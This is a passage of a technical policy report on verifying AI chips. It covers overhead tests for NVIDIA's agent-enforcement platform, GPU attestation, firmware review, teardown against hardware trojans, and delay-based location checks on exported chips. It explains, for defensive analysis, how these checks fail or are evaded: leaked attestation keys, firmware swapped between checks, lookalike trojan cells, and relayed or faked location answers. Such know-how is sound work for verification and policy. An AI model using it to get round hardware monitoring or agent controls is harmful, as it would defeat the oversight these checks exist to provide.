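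Issuing the licenses would also add overhead. In a separate calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 circuits on each of a million chips, with two licenses per circuit per day. This comes to about 23,000 licenses per second.

EQTY Lab, a startup that sells software for certifying how an AI system was trained and run, quotes an overhead of 10%. The figure comes from a single sentence in Morrison's talk about a medical-imaging demonstration, *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* (2025). Morrison said the overhead was "only 10% of the compute asset", which could refer to running time or hardware price, and gave no baseline or method.

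Ansari notes that the published literature has not addressed how a guarantee processor, a separate chip that would inspect everything entering and leaving an AI chip, would affect performance. It would have to inspect a lot of traffic. Yin and Wang measured 510 gigabytes per second between two B300s in confidential mode, about five times BlueField-4's maximum network speed. If the processor couldn't keep up, jobs that communicate a lot would slow down most, as in the 90% example above.

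### A protocol for measuring overhead

An outsider could measure the overhead of NVIDIA's agent platform by running the same jobs on one server in four configurations: with no enforcement, with OpenShell alone, with OpenShell and Sentry, and with OpenShell and ordinary security software on the server. Comparing the first two would measure OpenShell's overhead, which NVIDIA claims is "minimal". Comparing the last two would test NVIDIA's claim that Sentry increases agent capacity by up to 20%.

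The tester should restart the server before every run. Asad and Grunseid once measured a 16% loss on a job whose true loss was about 2%, because earlier work had left the GPU in a bad state.

The tester should tune each configuration separately and compare the best results. On a B300 with default settings, Yin and Wang measured 4,522 tokens per second in normal mode and 3,550 in confidential mode, a loss of 21%. Changing one scheduling setting raised the confidential figure to 4,104 but lowered the normal figure to 4,153, so comparing the two modes under that setting gives a loss of only 1%. But a customer without confidential computing would keep the default and get 4,522, so the real loss is 9%.

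The jobs should be real agent tasks, in which agents read files, call tools, wait for answers and continue. Many of the benchmarks above send a steady stream of similar requests to a model, which can miss overhead that matters for agents. For example, while an agent waits for a tool, the server may move the agent's saved context out of the GPU's memory to make room for other work. Yin and Wang found that when the server had to restore saved context, confidential mode increased the wait for the first token by 131%. A good main measure is tasks finished correctly per hour, because work lost to wrongful stops would lower it. The tester should also report the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of delay.

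Sentry also needs a realistic set of rules for the test, because with no rules it would have almost nothing to check. The rules could cover the services, files and credentials that a real company's agents use, and the AI models that detect drift could be switched on. Testers could then repeat the test with ten times as many rules to see whether the overhead grows with the number of rules.

A separate machine should send the requests and time the replies. NVIDIA restricts precise timers inside the GPU in confidential mode because they could leak information, and Asad and Grunseid warn that one common timer can return negative durations. The power meter should cover the whole server, including the DPU. The report should give the price of any extra hardware and the amount of memory the enforcement takes. On a B200, confidential computing reserves 700 megabytes, about 0.4% of the total.

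The tester should publish the versions and settings of everything, as NVIDIA did in its Blackwell post, along with the scripts and the result of every run. Single runs can mislead, as Asad and Grunseid's repeated measurements of the same job on eight B200s show. Two single runs gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%, while two sets of five gave 3.6% and 2.8%. If single comparisons have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the average of 16 estimates the loss to within about 1 point, with 95% confidence.

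Testing four configurations at three levels of load, 16 times each, takes 192 runs. If each run lasts 20 minutes and restarting the server takes another ten, one server could finish in four days.

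## Can an outsider check that a chip and its firmware are what the vendor says?

Test results for speed, containment or overhead apply only to the chip and firmware tested in the laboratory. A customer or regulator who wants to rely on them has to know that a server in somebody else's data center contains the same kind of chip and runs the same firmware. The usual method is attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about itself. Attestation is good at catching unapproved firmware, but it can't show whether the approved firmware deserves trust or whether the silicon matches its design.

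### How attestation works

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process for NVIDIA's H100. They work at IBM and Ohio State University, and they pieced the process together partly by intercepting what passed between the chip and its software. It has five steps:

1. During manufacturing, the chip receives a unique secret key, burned into tiny fuses. Only a security processor inside the chip can read it. NVIDIA signs a certificate confirming that the key belongs to a genuine NVIDIA chip.
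2. At start-up, the chip first runs code that nobody can change after manufacture. The chip then checks and loads the replaceable firmware and computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the firmware changes. It combines the secret with these measurements to produce a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware leads to a different key.
3. The verifier sends a random number that it has never used before. Without this challenge, a dishonest operator could record a good reply, load other firmware and keep sending the old reply.
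4. The chip returns a report with 64 measurement records, signed with the attestation key. Five certificates connect that key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, because a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the others.
5. The verifier downloads the reference values for the driver and firmware versions named in the report, checks NVIDIA's signature on them and compares them with the measurements. A single mismatch means the chip is not in the expected state.

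BlueField-3 works in a similar way. According to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates*, the DPU hashes its hardware configuration together with the first replaceable code, and separately hashes the firmware that runs afterward. But Sentry runs on BlueField-4. NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)* lists the network devices with published reference values, and it includes BlueField-3 but not BlueField-4. The list may not have been updated yet. Until NVIDIA publishes reference values for BlueField-4, there or elsewhere, a customer who gets a signed reply from a BlueField-4 has no public values to compare it with.

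### What a valid reply proves

A valid reply proves that somebody holding a key certified by NVIDIA signed those measurements after the verifier sent its challenge. If the key is still secret and the start-up code measures the firmware accurately, the chip loaded firmware that NVIDIA approved. This rules out some real attacks, such as an operator replacing the firmware with a version that doesn't enforce the rules.

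Passing this check does not prove that the firmware is free of flaws. A flawed version passes because NVIDIA's reference value is the hash of that flawed version. The chip measures firmware as it loads, so an attacker who later exploits a flaw to alter the running program may leave the measurements unchanged.

Periodic checks can also miss firmware that runs only between them. Fleet Intelligence, an NVIDIA service for monitoring large numbers of GPUs, checks their integrity daily or on demand. Between daily checks, an operator could restart a chip with other firmware, use it for several hours and then restore the approved version. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, suggests sending challenges at random times and putting a counter on the chip that goes up whenever the chip runs without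 properly signed firmware.

A valid reply also doesn't show that enforcement is effective. A DPU could run genuine firmware with a policy that allows everything. Each operator writes its own policy, so NVIDIA can't publish a reference value for it. The verifier would need a separate signed measurement of the policy and would have to know which hash to expect. Even then, a second network card could carry traffic around the DPU.

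Finally, a valid reply can't show that the secret key never leaked. Anyone with the key could program an ordinary computer to answer every challenge correctly without an AI chip. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call protecting this key the main security issue for chips that report their own location. NVIDIA can revoke a leaked key's certificate, but only after somebody discovers the leak.

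The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops shared designs for data center hardware, describes a partial remedy using Caliptra, an open-source security component that chip makers can build into their products. Caliptra lets the operator burn additional random values into a chip when it arrives. The chip then derives an identity from both the factory secret and the new values, so a thief who copied only the factory secret can't imitate it. This protects an operator from its suppliers but does much less for a regulator who distrusts the operator, because an operator who obtained the factory secret would know the added values too.

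### NVIDIA checks NVIDIA

NVIDIA describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that systems are authentic, unmodified and operating as intended. The confirmation is independent of the company that runs the server but not of NVIDIA, which runs all the attestation services listed in its *Architecture Overview*.

| What the check relies on | Supplier | What a verifier could use instead |
|---|---|---|
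| Chip and identity key | NVIDIA | Nothing for the chip; BlueField-3 has room for a customer's own certificates beside NVIDIA's |
| Firmware | NVIDIA | Nothing, unless NVIDIA permits it |
| Reference values | NVIDIA | Its own values, if it can rebuild the firmware from source code |
| Comparison | NVIDIA's cloud service | NVIDIA's local verifier, or a program of its own |
| Record of revoked certificates | NVIDIA | Its own list of suspect chips, as a supplement |

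NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that for network products the company both endorses the devices and supplies the reference values, and that others can build their own verifiers. An outside verifier can therefore compare a device's measurements with the reference values. But that comparison is the easiest part of the process to replace, and even a perfect comparison shows only that the chip matches the values NVIDIA supplied.

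NVIDIA's documentation steers customers toward its cloud service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), in a guide titled *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. The "Most Secure" label makes sense if the threat is a dishonest operator, who might tamper with a verifier on its own machine. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the service, it runs in a hardware-protected area and signs its results. The *Introduction* also discloses that NVIDIA collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU, so a regulator who uses the service tells NVIDIA which chips it is inspecting. The free research version comes "AS-IS" under its NVIDIA (2025) terms.

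Involving another company doesn't necessarily remove the need to trust the chip's vendor. Intel describes an arrangement with "two independent verifiers", its own service and NVIDIA's, but NVIDIA's service still checks the GPU, using NVIDIA's reference values.

How much this matters depends on whom the verifier distrusts. A hospital gets useful protection if it rents GPUs from a cloud company and trusts NVIDIA more than it trusts that company. A government gets almost none if it fears that another government could order NVIDIA to sign special firmware, because NVIDIA could also publish a matching reference value and every verification step would succeed.

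Verifiers could, with little effort, make secret exceptions riskier for NVIDIA. NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* explains how anyone with an NVIDIA developer key can download the signed reference files. If verifiers in several countries kept copies and compared them, NVIDIA couldn't give one of them a different value for the same firmware version without leaving signed evidence. Somebody would still have to read the firmware to find out what it does.

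### Reading and rebuilding the firmware

Outside experts can learn only a limited amount about closed firmware. Gu and colleagues read roughly 4.2 million locations in the part of an H100's control space that the server can address. With confidential computing on, 1,042 of them still returned values other than zero or an error. The researchers couldn't determine whether those values pose a risk, because NVIDIA doesn't publish what each location does, so they asked the company to explain. They also couldn't confirm which processor inside the chip produces the attestation report. An NVIDIA talk named one, and the company's patents described another.

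Source review gives outsiders better access. The Open Compute Project runs a source review program called S.A.F.E., and *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes the process. The vendor gives an approved security firm its design documents and source code, along with access to its engineers. The reviewers start from a threat model, then look for flaws that could compromise a component. A broader review also covers how components interact, and the most demanding kind adds resistance to physical attack. The vendor then fixes the problems and the firm retests.

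S.A.F.E. reviews have no pass or fail result, and nothing from them becomes public unless the vendor asks. A missing report could therefore mean that nobody reviewed the product or the vendor kept the review private. According to Microsoft, AMD was among the first companies to try publishing a short audit of a GPU line, the MI300X. A web search on December 6, 2026 found no published S.A.F.E. report for an NVIDIA product, although a single search can't rule out that one exists.

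One of these reviews, by the security firm NCC Group, found 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, and the developers addressed them before the report came out. Caliptra had these flaws even though its purpose is security and its code is public. If a larger, closed product has no known flaws, that may only mean that few people have looked.

A review of source code is useful only if the chip runs the code the reviewers read. Reproducible builds can show that the official firmware was built from that code. The vendor publishes or shares the source code and the exact versions of the tools that turn it into firmware. An outsider builds the firmware with those tools and compares the result with the official firmware, after removing the vendor's signature. If they match bit for bit, the outsider can compute the reference value independently, and attestation can then show that a distant chip loaded the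 firmware the reviewers read.

Two builds of the same firmware source often have different hashes for innocent reasons. A tool may insert the current date or process files in a different order. Vendors have to remove such differences before a mismatch can be evidence of tampering. The build tools could also be compromised. In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable file, that adds a back door to programs whose source code is clean. One way to look for such a back door is to build the firmware with a second, unrelated compiler, although the files won't match exactly, so comparing them takes more work.

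Source review and reproducible builds cannot confirm what start-up code the factory permanently put in the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious firmware might hide its own properties, because firmware takes part in measuring itself. They suggest physically examining the memory that holds the firmware, ideally only the part that runs first.

### Taking the chip apart

A laboratory can inspect silicon directly by removing a chip's layers one at a time by polishing or etching, photographing each layer with an electron microscope, and comparing the images with the design or with a chip it trusts. This destroys the chip and can be expensive. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which connects the transistors to the wiring, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal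 layer.

*Detecting Manipulations in Microchips*, from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, reports the best-known public test of this method. Researchers imaged four chips and searched for 40 changes without knowing what or where they were. Nobody could alter the finished chips, so a colleague who had designed them altered the design files instead, which created the same kind of mismatch that a dishonest factory would.

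| Process generation | Result |
|---|---|
| 90, 65 and 40 nanometers | Found every change |
| 28 nanometers | Missed three changes |
| All four chips | Found 37 of 40 changes, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells |

A cell is a small block of transistors that performs one logical operation. The test wrongly flagged only about 1 cell in 3,000, but fewer than 1 in 14 of the flagged cells had really changed, so someone would have to rule out the rest by hand. At that rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. NVIDIA's leading AI chips now have more than 200 billion transistors and use manufacturing processes much finer than 28 nanometers, so the test doesn't show that the same laboratory could inspect one. The researchers also photographed only the lowest layers, so they did not test for changes in the wiring above.

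Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, later reanalyzed the same images with software that compares the positions of the tiny vertical connections in each cell. It found all of the original changes and raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

But some cells that do different things looked identical in the images. There were five such pairs at 28 nanometers, one each at 90 and 40, and none at 65. In a simulated design, swapping only a few lookalike cells disabled a processor's access checks. The original test used less carefully chosen changes, so its detection rate probably overstates how well the method would work against an expert attacker.

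Dorschel and colleagues attribute most of the problem to cells that look alike rather than to poor images. They recommend that designers of sensitive chips avoid these cells, which laboratories can identify in advance. More specialized microscopy might distinguish some of the pairs, but using it on a whole chip would be expensive.

Designers can also arrange a chip so that a factory has little room to add anything. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a competition in which four teams, of 23 chip designers in total, defended layouts for a 7-nanometer process against three attackers. A careful layout reduces the need for inspection, but even the best-optimized layouts had weaknesses that the attackers could exploit, so inspection is still necessary.

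### How many chips to destroy

Inspection destroys the chip, so the verifier has to inspect a random sample and infer the condition of the rest. If 1% of a large shipment is altered, inspecting 299 chips gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one that is. This is the same formula that gives the number of trials for late quarantines.

The figure of 299 chips assumes that the laboratory recognizes every altered chip it examines. If it recognizes 90% of them, the verifier needs 332 chips for the same confidence. If the attacker used cells that look identical in the images, no sample is large enough. Baker and colleagues cite a price of $30,000 per H100, so 299 chips would cost about $9 million before any laboratory work.

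The right sample size depends on how the attacker made the change. A factory that alters the template for a layer changes every chip made from it, so inspecting a handful may be enough. A single altered chip slipped into a shipment of 10,000 is much harder to find, because a sample of 299 would have only a 3% chance of including it. The verifier should choose the sample from its own delivery after it arrives, because a supplier that chooses the sample, or knows which chips the verifier will inspect, can keep the altered ones out.

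Inspection is also slow, since a modern chip can have up to 100 layers. Baker and colleagues propose photographing a different layer on each of many copies at the same time. This works well if every chip has the same alteration. But if only 1% of chips are altered, each on just one of 100 layers, a laboratory that photographs one random layer per chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing the change each time. It would need almost 30,000 chips for a 95% chance of finding an alteration, compared with 299 if it photographed every layer. When the verifier expects targeted changes, examining only the security-critical part of each chip, as they also suggest, is probably a better way to save time.

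### When the verifier distrusts the designer

Everything above assumes that the design itself can be trusted. If the designer put in a back door, a chip containing it will still match the design. Baker and colleagues note that research on hardware security often assumes a dishonest factory and an honest designer, but a government that relies on a rival's chips can't assume that either is honest.

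That government would need the source code for the chip's design and would have to search it for back doors. It would then need to confirm that this code produces the layout in the microscope images. It could work backward from the images to the circuit, or run the design software again, the hardware equivalent of a reproducible build. Both methods are hard. Chip-design software can produce a different layout each time, and running it for a single design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to its source code among the problems that still need research.

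A distrusted designer also undermines attestation. The designer normally has the authority to sign firmware updates, so the verifier needs a way to revoke that authority. The verifier also needs reference values from a source other than the designer. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides create these values together by simulating a correct start-up inside a computing environment that keeps each side's secrets from the other. They acknowledge that such an environment is only as secure as the hardware it runs on. So the two sides would already need some hardware they both trust.

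### Six challenges and a simpler device

Baker and colleagues list six challenges in gaining confidence in the security features of AI chips. They describe the first two as current or historical problems and the other four as inherent. To get around many of these, they propose putting verification in separate devices that both sides have examined. The last column of the table below covers how far that would help.

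| Challenge | The problem in AI chips | Would a separate, simple device help? |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track records | Researchers with small budgets have broken leading companies' security features, though some products have improved | Not at first, because a new device has no record |
| Lacking security practices | Companies rarely invite leading outside experts to attack their chips | Yes, if both sides attack the design before adopting it |
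| Performance against security | Stronger protection can slow a chip or delay its release | Mostly, because the device does not run the AI workload |
| Untrusted supply chains | The verifier may distrust the designer, the factory or both | Partly, because the verifier can choose the supplier and has less to inspect |
| Untrusted surroundings | The chip's owner may control the building and the network | No, it still needs seals, cameras or inspections |
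| Lack of adaptability | Nobody can repair most hardware flaws after manufacture | Partly, because small devices should be cheaper to replace |

Part of the second challenge is open to dispute. Baker and colleagues write that leading AI chips, such as NVIDIA's GPUs, lack a region dedicated solely to security. Gu and colleagues, however, describe a processor in the H100 that NVIDIA designed specifically for confidential computing, and another that handles secure start-up. Outsiders can't easily judge whether these processors meet the stricter standard, because NVIDIA has disclosed so little about them.

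The last challenge is the most expensive. Replacing four million H100s because of a flaw in their security features would cost about $120 billion at the same price per chip. Fixing a flaw in a small monitoring device would cost much less, and the AI chips could stay in place.

The case for separate devices is strongest when the thing to verify is simple. A device that only records traffic needs far less code than a GPU, so outsiders have a realistic chance of reading and rebuilding all of it. The verifier can also buy devices from competing suppliers and compare their results, which would probably differ if one device had a back door. Tearing down 299 of these devices also costs far less than tearing down 299 AI chips.

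A device outside the chip has to infer what happens inside it. Baker and colleagues think the main advantage of features built into the chip is that they can observe code and data directly. In their view, no one has yet solved the problem of confirming from recorded traffic that a group of chips ran only the work its owner declared. There is also too much traffic to store in full, so the device would have to sample it or process it as it arrives. Encryption can hide the contents altogether, and confidential computing encrypts much of the traffic by design.

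NVIDIA's DPU has some of the advantages of a separate device, since it doesn't run the agent and a customer can replace it without replacing the GPUs. But it isn't simple, because it runs a web gateway, file controls, a memory scanner and possibly AI models. It also comes from the same company as the GPUs, so a verifier who distrusts NVIDIA's other chips has no reason to trust the DPU.

A simpler device could still check some of the DPU's work. If Sentry reports that it quarantined an agent at noon, a packet recorder from another supplier can show whether the server sent anything after noon, even if the traffic is encrypted. The recorder can't show whether Sentry's gateway should have allowed an encrypted upload at 11:59. To judge that, the verifier would need the decrypted request from the DPU or another party that holds the keys.

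## Can anyone verify where exported chips are and how they are used?

A company that rents servers may be able to persuade the data center to put a recorder on a cable, but a government checking whether an exported chip is still in Malaysia often has no such access, and the chip's owner may be lying. The United States bars sales of NVIDIA's best AI chips to China, but smugglers take many there anyway. The research group Epoch AI estimated that smuggled GPUs provide about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

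A country that buys the chips may instead fear that they send too much information to the country that designed them, or that someone abroad could switch them off.

### How delay limits distance

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, and a verifier can use this to work out the farthest away a chip could be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer that proves its identity. The server times the exchange on its own clock. Since the signal has to go out and back, a round trip of *t* milliseconds means that the chip is at most this far away:

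200 × *t*/2 = 100*t* kilometers

A 5-millisecond round trip therefore puts the chip within 500 kilometers of the server.

The owner can delay the answer but can't make it arrive early. Holding it back for 10 milliseconds adds 1,000 kilometers to the possible distance. Forwarding the message to a chip hidden in another country also takes time, so it can't make that chip seem closer than it is. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far from one. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore might be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, or close to the server on a slow connection.

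How useful this is depends on how far the chip's approved location is from China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province to Singapore, is almost 2,000 kilometers away, so an answer that reaches a server in Singapore within 19 milliseconds rules out China. Hanoi is only about 140 kilometers from the Chinese border. A server there would need an answer within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China, and network equipment and the chip's own calculations could easily take longer.

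Subtracting the time the chip normally takes to sign its answer is risky, because a smuggler may find a way to sign faster. If the verifier subtracts 3 milliseconds and the chip signs in 1, the chip could be 200 kilometers farther away than the result suggests. It is also risky to assume that signals travel no faster than light in fiber. Radio signals travel through air at almost 300 kilometers per millisecond, so a smuggler with a private microwave link could answer in 5 milliseconds from up to 750 kilometers away. A cautious verifier would use the higher speed and accept a larger circle of possible locations.

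### How accurate is it?

The most precise published figure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, which is too coarse to tell neighboring data centers apart. A signal travels that distance and back through optical fiber in about a third of a millisecond, so reaching that accuracy would require a server close to the chip and almost no delay apart from the travel time.

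Other estimates are less precise. Tim Fist, a former engineer who works on AI policy, told reporters that the method would show which country a chip is in, according to TechSpot. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but harder to fake, and precise enough to help enforce export controls. IAPS also estimates that a software-only version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years.

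Country-level accuracy is enough for many export questions. But none of these figures is an error rate measured on chips whose owners were trying to hide them. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on NVIDIA's H100. Reuters, citing two people with direct knowledge, reported in 2025 that Google already tracks the location of its AI chips. Google owns both those chips and the buildings they are in, so its tracking doesn't have to work against a dishonest owner.

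### Chips that don't answer, and answers without a chip

IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that delay checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Chips can't respond to a landmark server until they are installed, so a smuggler who diverts a shipment before then doesn't have to defeat the check.

An installed chip that stops responding may be in China, or it may be broken, switched off or behind a new firewall. If a verifier monitors 100,000 chips and 0.5% of them are offline for ordinary reasons on a given day, it has 500 cases to explain. Waiting two weeks before investigating would remove most of the innocent cases but would also give a smuggler a two-week head start. IAPS suggests using an anomaly to trigger a video or on-site inspection, and warns that owners could stage a video inspection or fake it with AI. CSET likewise recommends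 timed checks backed by a small number of physical inspections, because timed checks are more cost-effective.

A stolen key is worse than a chip that stops responding, because the verifier sees nothing wrong. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its identity key. A smuggler could then leave a computer holding the key in Malaysia and send the chip to China. The verifier would correctly measure the distance to that computer and conclude that the chip was still in Malaysia.

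Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognized chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. That is promising, but a national system would have to be very reliable. If it failed to recognize 0.1% of 100,000 genuine chips, every round of checks would produce 100 false alarms. Testers would also need to check whether a fingerprint changes as a chip ages or heats up, and whether another computer can imitate it.

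### What Fleet Intelligence reports, and to whom

NVIDIA's answer to smuggling is Fleet Intelligence, a free service that began as a tool for managing data centers. In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had privately demonstrated a way to estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers that NVIDIA runs (TRT World, *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*). NVIDIA announced the service that month as something customers could choose to install, and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program that collects data from each server.

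NVIDIA has not made clear how the released product determines location. NVIDIA's general release announcement describes health checks, inventory and attestation, but no delay-based check. The product groups servers by the site where the customer enrolled them. NVIDIA's (2026) description of the April version of the agent lists power, temperature, memory, network usage and much else, but not location. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), a Vietnamese article based on reporting by The Register, says the data does include network delay.

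The difference matters to a government because a dishonest owner can enroll a server under a false address and disguise its internet address by routing traffic through another country. A short delay to a landmark server is much harder to fake. Attestation helps establish which chip is answering, but this NVIDIA service supports it only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The service can monitor older Hopper chips, but without attestation.

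Press reports also disagree about whether NVIDIA sees the data:

| Report | What it says about the data |
|---|---|
| TechCrunch, quoted in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* | The tool "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" |
| Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* | NVIDIA does not automatically receive location data from every customer |
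| Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* | NVIDIA can see if its chips appear in places where they are not permitted |
| CafeF | Chips' signed data goes to NVIDIA's verification server |

NVIDIA's own documents resolve most of this. The agent normally streams its data to a cloud service that NVIDIA manages and sends attestation evidence to another NVIDIA service, so the data does reach NVIDIA's computers. That doesn't mean NVIDIA's export-control staff can look up any customer's chips, and the first two reports are probably about that kind of access. The agent can also write its data to local files, which a customer can keep. If the owner never installs the agent, the service receives nothing, so Fleet Intelligence can't find smuggled chips by itself.

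An outsider could check part of this account by installing the agent on a server and recording what it sends, but couldn't check who at NVIDIA opens the records afterward. Voltgrid News notes that NVIDIA didn't explain in its announcement whether the US government will receive the data outside formal audits.

### What 100,000 covered chips can't show

On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool lets them show the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, what chips they have and where. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that NVIDIA will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Earlier that month, according to Tom's Hardware, NVIDIA had begun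 requiring companies in Southeast Asia to enroll if they wanted to become official cloud partners.

NVIDIA gave no start date for the new requirement and no list of the chips it covers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for refusing. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies to "some" overseas providers.

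NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. According to Voltgrid News, no outside party has checked that number. NVIDIA also hasn't said how many chips it has sold in the same markets, so outsiders can't calculate what share the tool covers. Even a high share would reveal little about smuggling, because honest companies have good reason to enroll. An executive at a server company with customers in Malaysia told Martin that it would gladly adopt the tool if that helped to get chips approved. Smugglers often work through shell companies that resell the chips instead of running them as a neocloud would, and that disappear after the chips arrive.

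One recent case would be more informative than the total. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, said in November that servers with Blackwell chips reportedly found in Shanghai were units it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia late the previous year. If the customer had enrolled them in Fleet Intelligence, did the service raise an alert when they left Malaysia? If it hadn't enrolled them, would the new rule have required it to?

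NVIDIA's assurances about individual customers have the same weakness. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation over suspected chip smuggling and denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in November that NVIDIA had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one". Outsiders have only NVIDIA's word that the count was accurate, and even an accurate count shows only where the chips were that day.

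A direct test would measure how many moved chips the tool catches. With the owners' permission, the Commerce Department could secretly move enrolled servers between permitted countries and see whether the people monitoring the service noticed. If they caught all of 59 randomly chosen moves, the department could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 95% of similar ones. Because a server that reports its new address is easy to catch, the movers should also run a separate set of trials in which they try to avoid detection by disabling the agent or disguising the server's address.

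### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on May 9, 2025, and members of both parties introduced a House version six days later, according to Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, and by November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defense bill.

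On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to put the act in the final defense bill. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress had not yet passed that bill, but has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the act had changed very little in the negotiations.

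The act would require chipmakers to have a way of verifying where their advanced chips are and to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, but it doesn't specify a verification method. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that companies could use site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chips. These methods provide very different evidence. For example, a sworn statement may make it easier to prosecute someone for lying, but it doesn't help anyone detect the lie. How much outsiders would learn therefore depends mainly on which methods the Commerce Department accepts.

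The industry disputes whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, called the requirements new, unproven and potentially unworkable. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA representatives privately told him the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. NVIDIA hasn't confirmed this.

Trade associations have also asked for validation at "a global deployment scale" before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, calls this a catch-22 because nobody can test a system globally before deploying it. The associations are right that a demonstration on a few H100s isn't enough. But Fleet Intelligence already runs on more than 100,000 GPUs, so NVIDIA could do a large trial without waiting for Congress.

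The act would not let anyone disable a smuggled chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before going online. That bill would bring back the problem of the stolen key, with more at stake.

### Who is using the chip?

A chip can stay where its export license says while a Chinese company uses it over the internet, so checking the chip's location wouldn't reveal this use. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented chips abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. In November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted such rentals. Enforcing the new rule requires knowing who the customers are and how much computing they use.

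An outside researcher, Will Depue, has found a way to learn something about how chips are used without access to any data center. His method, published on November 12, 2026, identifies the type of chip that created a model. Before training starts, a program uses a fixed formula to fill the model with random-looking numbers, and the chip divides this work among its processing blocks. NVIDIA's Hopper chips have 132 blocks and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so the same formula produces a different arrangement of numbers on each. The researchers repeated this step on known chips and compared the results with published models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*.

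According to Fakti.bg's *AI's “DNA” reveals China's secrets*, six models from four Chinese companies matched Blackwell chips. For one DeepSeek model, Depue reproduced 445 rows of starting numbers exactly on a Blackwell B300, but an older H100 gave a different result. The method was also right for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. This is strong evidence, but a sample of 24 gives 95% confidence only that the method is right at least about 88% of the time.

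The finding doesn't show that anyone broke the law, because the companies may have rented the chips abroad. It also concerns only the chips that generated the starting numbers, and training could have continued on others. The method works only on models whose weights are public, and now that Depue has published it, a developer could avoid detection by generating the starting numbers on a permitted chip. Still, this is a rare case of an outsider needing no help from the chipmaker, the owner or a government to check how people use chips.

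### The dispute over back doors

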